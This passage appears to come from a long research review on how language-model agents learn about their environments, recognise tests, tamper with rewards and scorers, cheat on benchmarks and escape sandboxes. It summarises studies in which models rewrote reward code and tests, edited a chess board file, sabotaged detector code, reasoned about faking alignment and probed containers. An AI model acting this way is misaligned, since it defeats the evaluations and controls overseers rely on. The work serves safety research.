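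Virtual machines can still be a good choice despite the long list of escapes. After eight years of breaking hypervisors, Wojtczuk (2014) still judged them the best available way to isolate malicious code in *Poacher Turned Gamekeeper*. The main alternative was a sandbox that relies on the operating system's kernel, which gives attackers a lot of code to probe. The isolation is also deliberately one-sided. Ormandy and Tinnes, in *Virtualisation security and the Intel privilege model*, note that access from the host to the guest is acceptable and usually trivial, so whoever runs the host can watch the guest.

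### What the finders had

Like the collection of evolution stories, this record leaves out failed attempts and unreported successes, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a particular attacker is to escape from a particular virtual machine.

It is also weak evidence of what an optimizer would find by itself, because the early finders were all people with documentation and a motive. They could read processor manuals and, for open-source hypervisors, the code. They could also run a hypervisor on their own computer, crash it as often as they liked and inspect the host afterwards, much as the speedrunners did with their emulators, whereas an agent inside a guest normally sees only the guest. The finders' motives included prize money, professional reputation and, in Geffner's case, a job in security research.

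Automated tools have since taken over part of the search. *HYPER-CUBE* (2020) describes a program that feeds generated inputs to hypervisors and found 54 bugs in six of them. In a test on 14 of QEMU's imitation devices, it found bugs in eight, and it took less than ten minutes to get results that had taken an older tool nearly 60 days. A tool like this can find bugs without any knowledge of hypervisors. But its developers designed it to look for crashes, whereas the game-playing agents usually got no reward for causing one. A person still has to work out whether a crash could lead to an escape from the virtual machine.

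By 2026, AI agents had escaped virtual machines because people asked them to. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* describes one such case. Language models learn from much of the same documentation that people have used to find ways out of virtual machines.

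## Tests of what language models know about their surroundings

Thompson's circuits and the Q*bert networks started from random settings, so everything they depended on came from trial and error on one chip or in one game. A language model is first trained on text that covers operating systems, containers and virtual machines, the code of public benchmarks, and papers in which AI laboratories explain how they train and test their models. Before its first task, it may therefore have information about the kind of machine that runs the task, and perhaps about the task itself.

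A model can recall facts about its surroundings from text, infer them from the wording of a prompt, or use tools to look around. Researchers call the resulting knowledge situational awareness. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) define a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how people develop, test and deploy models like itself, can recognize which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself.

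The third part is easy to overlook. Berglund and colleagues imagine Brad Pitt, with amnesia, reading in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He won't look for the pills until it occurs to him that he might be that Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know how a safety test works but fail to connect that knowledge with the prompt it is given.

### Acting on facts from the training text

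Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can use a fact from its training when the prompt doesn't mention it. They invented seven chatbots with different habits, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which answers with a country's international calling code. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of these chatbots but gave it no examples of their answers. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to answer as that chatbot would, without writing out any reasoning first.

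GPT-3 was right at most 6% of the time after training on one description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times. It had scored 2% before this training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. The score rose to 17% when they trained it on 300 paraphrases of each description instead. Real training text is more like the paraphrases, because a well-known benchmark is described in different words in its own paper, other people's papers, code and blog posts.

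In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. The model had to combine a document linking the company to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. A version of Meta's LLaMA scored highest, at 9%, but even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions almost perfectly. A test that only measures whether a model can recite facts can therefore overstate how well it will use them.

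Text about AI also contains mistakes and rumours. In another experiment, two fictitious news sources disagreed about what 60 chatbots did, and the training data showed what 40 of them actually did. When one source was right about three quarters of those 40, GPT-3 repeated that source's account of the other 20 chatbots 92% of the time. It had learned to favour the more reliable source without being instructed to.

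The last experiment combined this kind of knowledge with reinforcement learning. Berglund and colleagues prepared two copies of a small LLaMA model. One read descriptions of all the chatbots, and the other read the same material without the descriptions of Pangolin. Both then had to write film reviews as Pangolin, in response to a prompt in English, for a reward of

*R* = sentiment + 10 × German,

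where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and German is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The copy that had not read about Pangolin wrote more and more positive reviews and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. It never discovered the bonus for German. The other copy was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16.

Turner's point about exploration explains the gap, since training can't reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. Suppose a model that has never read about Pangolin answers an English prompt in German once in a million times. A thousand batches of 64 reviews would probably include no German at all. If reading about Pangolin raised the chance to one in a hundred, about half of all batches would include a German review, which training could then reinforce. Both copies had the same access, reward and reinforcement. They differed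 only in discovery, because of a few documents that made up less than a tenth of the preparatory training data.

After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots. It had needed the descriptions to find the bonus, but it no longer relied on them. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that this habit had not come from any knowledge.

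The experiment was easier than a real case because the researchers wrote the hint themselves and put it in a small set of documents. A hint about a real scorer would be a few sentences among trillions of words. But the models were small by today's standards and had no chance to reason in writing, so current models might score higher than these low results.

### Telling a test from real use

In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a large set of questions for language models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes its three components: what a model knows about itself, whether it can recognize circumstances such as testing or deployment, and whether it can act on this understanding. A simple prompt of this kind tells the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. To answer correctly, the model has to apply a general instruction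 to itself, which the amnesiac actor fails to do.

However, a correct answer to that prompt is weak evidence that the model inferred it. As Berglund and colleagues point out, developers reward chatbots for accurate statements about themselves, so a model may have learned to say "I am an AI" much as it learned to be polite. Recognizing a test is harder to explain this way, because no developer can tell a model in advance which conversations will be tests. One part of the 2024 dataset covers this ability, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). It is also one of the 15 abilities in *AwarenessBench* (2026), which asks models to judge whether they are in deployment, fine-tuning or evaluation.

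Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues studied it systematically in 2025. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), they found that models distinguished tests from real use with an accuracy well above chance, across a range of tasks and prompt formats. After the researchers removed explicit markers, the models could still tell the difference from something in the style or content of the tests.

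A model's internal activity also contains information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only that activity. But a classifier can succeed because tests are longer or tidier than ordinary requests, so its success doesn't prove that the model draws any conclusion from the difference.

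A model that recognizes tests at a rate well above chance can still be wrong most of the times it suspects one, if tests are rare. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, and one conversation in a thousand is a test. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will flag 80 of the 100 tests and 9,990 real conversations, so more than 99% of its suspicions are wrong. Its test results could still mislead testers. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would behave well in 80% of tests but only 10% of real conversations.

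Models also bring up the possibility of a test without being asked. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, did so during a test of information retrieval. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes several examples from Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning. In one, the model sent an email at what it understood to be six in the morning, but the mail system showed it as sent at eight. The model wrote in its reasoning that this "might be a simulation artifact" and carried on without mentioning it. Such a mismatch can suggest a simulated environment, much as an implausible combination of hardware can suggest that a program is running in a virtual machine. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote "My trust in reality is fading" during a training run with seemingly contradictory or impossible demands.

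Training can encourage this kind of thinking even if nobody intends it to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that OpenAI's o3 and newer models came to reason more about their own situation during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. One plausible explanation is that a model often scores higher if it works out what its scorer checks.

These remarks all come from tests or training, where a model that suspects it is in an artificial environment is always right. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would therefore look perfectly aware. To learn whether a model can tell tests from real use, researchers also need to count how often it makes such remarks to real users.

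### What a suspicious model does

Evaluation awareness matters for safety because, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results in deciding whether and how to release a model. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, but the evidence is mixed. According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, awareness sometimes made Gemini models act more safely in the post's tests and sometimes less safely. In the unsafe cases, a model might decide that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass.

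*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of a real incident involving OpenAI's agents, contains a similar case. The agents frequently said that their task was a test and often guessed what kind. Their most common guess was that the task was impossible and the testers wanted to see whether they would make up an answer. One model, GLM 5.2, couldn't fetch a file because the network relay it needed was broken. It considered whether it was being tested for making up answers, but decided that its capabilities were being tested, which led it to try creative hacks that went beyond its task.

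The guess about the test's purpose therefore mattered more than the belief that it was a test. An agent has a reason to report the broken relay if it suspects a test of honesty, but a reason to get around it if it suspects a test of ingenuity. The researchers don't think awareness of being tested was the main cause of what they saw, and they note that OpenAI's agents had also recognized a public benchmark, *ExploitGym*, during the original incident. A model can correctly believe it is in a test and still do something that has consequences outside the test.

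### Tests that require the model to use what it knows

Phuong and colleagues (2025) designed eleven challenges in which an agent has to act on facts about its own setup. In one, a settings file limits the agent to very short outputs, but the task needs longer ones, so the agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its settings. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge and reported in November 2025 that the model had solved three of the eleven. The company concluded that the model lacked the situational awareness needed to undermine human control. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* has a capability level for stealth and situational awareness.

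The eleven challenges overlap a lot, so three out of eleven may not be as low as it sounds. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument about the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was based on the same challenges. They found that nine of the eleven depend on whether the agent realizes that it has to change a settings file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests in total.

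A failure is also hard to interpret. An agent might fail because it gives up too early, uses its tools badly, or understands its situation but chooses not to act on that understanding. In the broken-tool challenge, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that its calculator gave wrong answers and considered repairing it. But it reasoned that in environments of this sort it is usually best to stick with an odd tool, because its answers might be checked against the tool's results. An agent that followed this reasoning would fail a test of situational awareness because it had considered how the test might be scored.

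The reviewers' most practical objection is that an agent may not need to work out its surroundings, because a company that deploys one often gives it internal documentation, passwords or a description of the network. An agent that keeps notes can also build up a picture over many sessions, whereas the challenges mostly take place in a single session and provide very little information at the start. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably do the specific things tested, and weak evidence that it lacked situational awareness in real use. Gemini 3 Pro's score has the same weaknesses and is now a year old, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

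### Looking around with tools

Tools give an agent better evidence about its surroundings than memory does. Aonzo and colleagues compare agents with tools to malware that checks for signs of analysis before it does any harm. Access to files can reveal parts of the test software, a list of running programs can reveal monitoring, a clock allows timing checks, and a network connection lets an agent compare what it has been told with the outside world. Rutkowska's Red Pill tested whether a computer was virtual, while an agent can try to determine whether its actions have real consequences, using the meaning of what it finds as well as the technical details. According to Aonzo and colleagues, the evidence that AI agents use such clues to evade tests is preliminary.

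*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the most detailed public experiment on what an agent can find out about its surroundings. Researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At the start, the agent could not reach outside networks, only internal relays that passed its requests to the language models it ran on.

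The agent found out a lot from details that were there for other reasons:

| Kind of clue | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Domain names in network settings and security certificates | The name of the institute |
| A username in the container's network settings | The full name of an employee |
| Hardware identifiers and software version labels | The cloud provider and the hardware in use |
| The agent's own settings files | How the institute routes and authenticates requests to language models |
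| The names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models | An accurate timeline of the institute's research themes |

These clues come from ordinary practices rather than flaws in the usual sense. Computers use domain names to find each other and certificates to prove their identity, and researchers give models descriptive names so they can find them again. The container could keep the agent away from other programs' files, as intended, and still be full of information about the people who built it. Even a list of model names, read in order, can show what a laboratory has been working on.

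After each round, AISI's researchers tried to remove or disguise the clues the agent had used, and the agent repeatedly found more inventive ways to recover the same information. They once added a layer to conceal the institute's internal addresses, but the agent still identified the institute by name from a different source. Garfinkel and colleagues had found the same imbalance in virtual machines, where the defender has to hide every clue because the program inside needs only one.

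AISI changed the machine several times, and the agent's methods changed with it, so the agent was not simply reciting something it had read. But it needed what it had read to interpret what it found. AISI reports that the agent concluded it was in a sandboxed evaluation by combining the nature of its deployment with what it knew about the institute's work. In the same sandbox at a company nobody had written about, the agent might have found the company's name but learned much less from it.

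Removing every detail wouldn't solve the problem, because AISI notes that an empty environment can itself signal a test. A computer that people use for work collects old files, half-finished projects and other people's messages, so an agent that finds none of these has evidence that it is being tested. Unvarying inputs gave Ofria's digital organisms a similar clue. Aonzo and colleagues recommend making tests more like real use by letting the agent work with realistic services while the testers block any action that can't be undone. They also suggest running the same task in several setups and reporting the worst result.

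The OpenClaw experiment shows what an agent can discover when someone tells it to look, but not how often agents look on their own. The models in Thaman's tests did search without being told to, but they were looking for ways to finish a task. An agent with an ordinary job has little reason to find out its operator's name unless the name would help it do the job or predict how someone will score it.

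OpenClaw followed its instructions and reported what it found, but an agent could also act on such information. AISI raises the possibility that an agent could deliberately underperform once it recognized a test, or use what it learned to find weak points in the sandbox. An agent that looked around for its own purposes might not report its findings, so testers would have to rely on logs of its commands. Aonzo and colleagues therefore recommend treating unexplained environment probing as a warning sign in itself.

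### The chips that run the model

OpenClaw identified the hardware of its sandbox, but its language model ran elsewhere, and the agent reached the model only by sending requests through the relays. In Anthropic's terms, the agent had inspected its hands, and it could learn nothing directly from them about the computer that serves as its brain.

A model may still be able to guess which chips run its weights. Berglund and colleagues expected larger models to form detailed internal pictures of earlier language models, including the companies that created them and the hardware they run on. A model could then reason that large models run on specialized chips in data centres and that its developer reportedly uses a certain brand, so it probably runs on that brand. This guess is sensible and will often be right, but the model would give the same answer if its developer moved it to different chips.

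o3's search for stored answers that didn't exist shows that confidence doesn't distinguish such a guess from knowledge. A better test would run the same weights on two types of chip and ask the model each time which chip it is running on. Suppose 80% of the requests go to chip A. A model that always answers "A" would score 80% and appear to know its hardware. Scoring each chip separately would give 100% on chip A and 0% on chip B, which would show that the answer doesn't depend on the hardware.

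A model's answer can change with the chip only if information about the chip reaches the model. The developer might name the hardware in the model's instructions, or a tool might have access to the computer that runs the weights. Different chips can also round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word of the output, so rounding could in principle serve as a side channel. To use it, a model would have to detect a pattern in its own calculations and link it to the right chip. Ordinary training does little to teach this, because most tasks have the same best answer regardless of the chip.

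## Training experiments and tests on tampering with the score

An agent may know a lot about its scorer and still not tamper with it. Researchers study what makes agents tamper in two ways. They train agents in environments where tampering raises the score and watch whether agents learn to do it, or they give already trained models a task with a shortcut and count how many take it. Only the training experiments can show how the tendency to tamper arose.

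### A reward stored in blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts the reward channel inside the simulated world, where the agent can reach it. The agent collects apples in a simulated room, and a program records each reward as the distance between two blocks in the same room. The agent reads its reward from that distance, which it can change by picking up the blocks.

The program records a reward of *r* by placing one block *r* units from the original position of the other block, the base. An agent that has carried the base *d* units in the right direction therefore reads *r* + *d*. A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), notes that moving the first block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base corrupts all later ones. A small apple is worth 1, so carrying the base five units would add the value of five small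 apples to the reading at every step from then on.

Kumar and colleagues describe three agents. The first, which learned from the recorded rewards, ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. The second learned by imitating a skilled demonstrator, whose recommended actions the program recorded in the blocks. It gathered apples and left the blocks alone. The third learned from ratings of its individual actions and tried to maximize each rating separately. It also mostly gathered apples, but it picked up a block when an apple brought it right next to one.

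All three behaved as theory predicts, including theory that uses causal diagrams to trace how an agent can get its reward. But an agent could easily discover how to tamper here, because if it wandered around the room it would eventually bump into a block and see its reward change. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from carelessness. They can only measure how far the readings differ from what the program wrote.

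### From flattery to the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns minor forms of gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks that became gradually easier to abuse. In early tasks, the model could score well by flattering users, for example by agreeing with their politics. In later ones, it could edit the checklist that determined its score.

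For the last task, the researchers gave the model what looked like its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward, and asked it to choose how many more training steps to run. They did not ask it to change the reward code, and the model had never trained on this task.

The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A control model that had not gone through the sequence never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

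A tampering rate of one trial in 728 would have mattered if training had continued on the last task. In batches of 64 attempts, tampering would have appeared about once every 11 batches, and reinforcement could then have made it more common. The control model's true rate was probably below one in 33,000, so its first success would have taken more than 500 batches on average. Training on flattery and checklists therefore probably made reward tampering at least 45 times more likely, although none of those tasks involved reward code.

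Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to game the early tasks, which reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. So correcting the misbehaviour that trainers can easily see may not remove everything the model learned from it.

The experiment made tampering easier than usual by using only tasks designed to be gameable and, in the last one, putting the reward code where the model could see it. Even then, the model left the code unchanged more than 99.8% of the time.

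### Supplying the knowledge first

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, started with a pretrained model, which had learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. They told it how to cheat on coding tests, in one version of the experiment by training it on invented documents that described the cheats, and in another by putting the information in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing tasks they knew were open to these cheats.

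The three types of cheat all tampered with the score. One made the comparison with the correct answer succeed whatever the program produced, another ended the test run early in a way that looked like success, and the third changed the results the testing tool reported.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They were more surprised that its scores on all their tests of misaligned behaviour got worse at the same time, although they had not trained it on any of that behaviour. When they asked the model to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and the detectors it produced were only 65% as effective as those from a baseline model. It also cooperated with fictional criminals, and in half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims.

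After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Changing the wording of the training prompt worked better. The researchers added a line that described the cheating as acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses the method to train Claude.

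MacDiarmid and colleagues think the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthened the rest of that character unless the prompt had made the cheating legitimate. So two training runs can reinforce the same commands and produce different models, depending on how the model interprets those commands. Thompson's evolved circuits had nothing like this, since a circuit can't interpret its method as allowed or forbidden.

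The experiment also tested whether prior knowledge removes the discovery barrier, and for these cheats it did. Once the model knew the tricks, ordinary training on real tasks was enough to make it use them regularly. The Pangolin experiment has a cleaner comparison because one copy of its model never read the crucial facts, but MacDiarmid and colleagues used much more realistic tasks. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the hints themselves. The cheats in the MacDiarmid experiment were also short, and a capable model might have found some of them by trial and error.

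Agents can also gain knowledge from other agents, without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and some learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33% of these agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

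An accepted cheat shows an agent how to cheat and also suggests that cheating is fine. To separate these effects, Vaid changed only whether the cheat was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and most still copied it when it was labelled as rejected, so approval made some difference but seeing the method was often enough. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

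### Whether training creates a taste for reward

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models suggested that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the models' later training also differed in other ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) adds four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first to reason, mostly by reinforcement learning. The paper's eight tests include writing code for unit tests, one of which is wrong, recording sales to meet a quota that valid sales can't reach, and summarizing several articles when one is missing.

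The second model exploited its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned particular habits from coding tasks in training. However, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't inspect the training runs, so they can't say how much of the increase comes from exploits that were rewarded in training and how much from a general style of reasoning. Some of the weaker models also couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

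A model can cheat out of habit without thinking about its scorer, for example by skipping difficult tests because that used to work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure more broadly how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the scorer rewards.

They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. According to one set, the scorer prefers a certain coding style and OpenAI's leaders prefer the alternative. The other set reverses the two. If *f* is the coding style, the measure is

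gap = (share of answers using *f* when the scorer prefers it) − (share using *f* when the leaders prefer it).

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the scorer's favour. A model that sided with the leaders would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. Because each copy has to choose between two authorities, the documents can't produce a large positive gap merely by making one style more familiar.

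Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of o3 from training that aimed only at capabilities. The gap tended to grow over training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The scorer's supposed preferences also affected the late snapshot's honesty much more than the early one's. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task, and whether it kept the promise depended heavily on what it thought the scorer rewarded.

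The researchers checked the measure on models that others had deliberately trained to reward hack. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It rose far less in one based on Kimi K2.5, which fits its trainers' view that the habit was not very deeply ingrained.

These results count against Turner's prediction that standard training won't spontaneously produce reward-seeking. But they don't meet the test Turner set, because the researchers had to plant the beliefs about the scorer, and because choosing a coding style doesn't interfere with the reward signal.

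Anthropic published a study of reward-seekers in August 2026. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the study found that models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misaligned behaviour. This agrees with MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding, but both studies come from Anthropic.

### What finished models do

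In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked its environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won by playing normally. OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

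These models could read the files and recognize a stored chess position, so they didn't have to discover a bug in the chess program. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older models without reasoning training, tried such workarounds only after the researchers hinted that normal play would fail.

o3 cheated far less often when it had a fair chance of doing the job. METR reported in June 2025 that it reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on a large suite of software tasks. The 43-fold difference mentioned earlier puts o3's rate on the AI research tasks at about 30%, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. Its methods included replacing the comparison between its answer and the correct one, and replacing the whole evaluator with something that always gave full marks.

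METR probably missed some cases. It looked for them in two ways, by checking for suspiciously high scores and by asking another model to review the runs. On the same runs of an older Claude model, both methods found the same two cases, the review alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. The standard way to estimate a total from two overlapping counts gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five found, though these counts are tiny.

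A year later, cheating had become a serious problem for measuring models' abilities. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. For example, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests, and it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

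The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

When a model cheats on a hard task, the run doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Leaving these runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

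Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range of rates in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's worst case, had a rate of 12.6%. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concludes that the details of a model's training have a large influence on cheating.

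The newest comparison shows much larger differences. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives each of 20 models an average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. A selection of the results, some of them from InternetUA, shows how far apart the models are:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
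| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An average over 25 scenarios can hide how cheating is distributed among them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The definition of cheating is also broad, since it includes crossing a boundary without touching the scorer. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using.

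Even with these reservations, cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% on the same scenarios are hard to reconcile with the idea that capability makes cheating unavoidable. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, has the lowest rate. Among the three Google DeepMind models in the table, the highest rate is almost eight times the lowest.

A low rate could still mean that a model has become better at hiding its cheating or at recognizing tests. In June 2026, METR warned that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer tendencies to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that model's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehaviour. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models from learning them in advance but not from noticing that they are being tested.

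### Do the tests invite cheating?

When a model is told to beat an unbeatable opponent and given control of the computer, it faces a task that a person might reasonably take as a puzzle whose solution is to change the board. The cybersecurity tests invite a similar misunderstanding, because evaluators ask a model to break into systems but object to some of the break-ins. METR acknowledges that models may see its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

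Instructions affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, first without any rule against cheating and then with increasingly strict ones. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got a similar improvement in some tasks by giving models an honest alternative. When models had permission to skip the impossible summary, all but one invented it less than 3% of the time. So some of the cheating in these tests happens because the task leaves the model no acceptable way to finish.

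But telling models not to cheat doesn't eliminate cheating. Under Kouremetis's strictest prompt, eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The methods also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. One possible reason is that models can learn which tricks exist from a list of prohibited ones.

In practice, a prompt writer can't list every exploit in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests this problem by planting detectable shortcuts in realistic computing tasks and varying how much information about them the prompt includes.

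METR had less success with o3. It added four instructions to one research task and ran each version 20 times. Three of them told o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. The fourth presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR acknowledges that this scenario was still rather contrived. It also paid people for high scores on its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did.

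A misunderstanding is even less likely when the model itself answers that the user would not approve. As mentioned earlier, o3 gave this answer ten times out of ten about one of its plans. But it gave the opposite answer just as reliably about cheating on some other tasks. AISI also found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, and some may have been defending themselves.

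An answer given afterwards also doesn't show what the model was considering when it acted, so the model's reasoning before the action is better evidence. AISI found cases in which a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Højmark and colleagues give a simpler example, from a model snapshot late in training, in which the request is hard to misunderstand. A user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a scorer that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

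There is also some evidence from ordinary use, where people wanted working software and weren't trying to provoke cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people who had no trouble with their agents had no reason to write one, so the complaints don't show how often agents do these things.

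## Sandbox tests: whether agents can get out and whether they do

An agent that stays in its sandbox may be unable to leave, or it may be able to leave but not do so. Researchers measure ability by telling an agent to escape and counting how often it succeeds. They measure inclination by giving it a different task in a sandbox it could easily leave and counting how often it leaves without permission.

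Neither number is the chance of an escape in ordinary use, which is roughly

*P*(escape) = *P*(tries) × *P*(succeeds, if it tries).

An agent that tries to escape in one session in a thousand and succeeds half the time escapes once in 2,000 sessions on average. But it would be wrong to multiply the attempt rate from one kind of test by the success rate from the other, because the sandboxes differ and an agent may try more often when it notices an easy way out.

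### Telling an agent to escape

SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, measures whether agents can get out of a sandbox. Researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI designed it and describe it in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026). The agent can run commands in a Linux container, usually with full administrator powers inside it. It is told that it is in a container and that its task is to get out, but not which weakness the researchers have introduced.

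The container runs inside a virtual machine, which holds a short secret text in a file that the agent can't normally read from inside the container. The agent succeeds if it submits exactly that text. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known weaknesses, so a successful escape should do no harm.

Checking for the exact text was useful because DeepSeek-R1 claimed to have escaped in 87% of the failed attempts that the researchers examined for such claims. It submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt.

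The benchmark has 18 tasks in three layers of the software that runs containers:

| Layer | What the software does | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Manages containers across a group of computers | 4 |
| Runtime | Creates and starts containers and sets their permissions | 8 |
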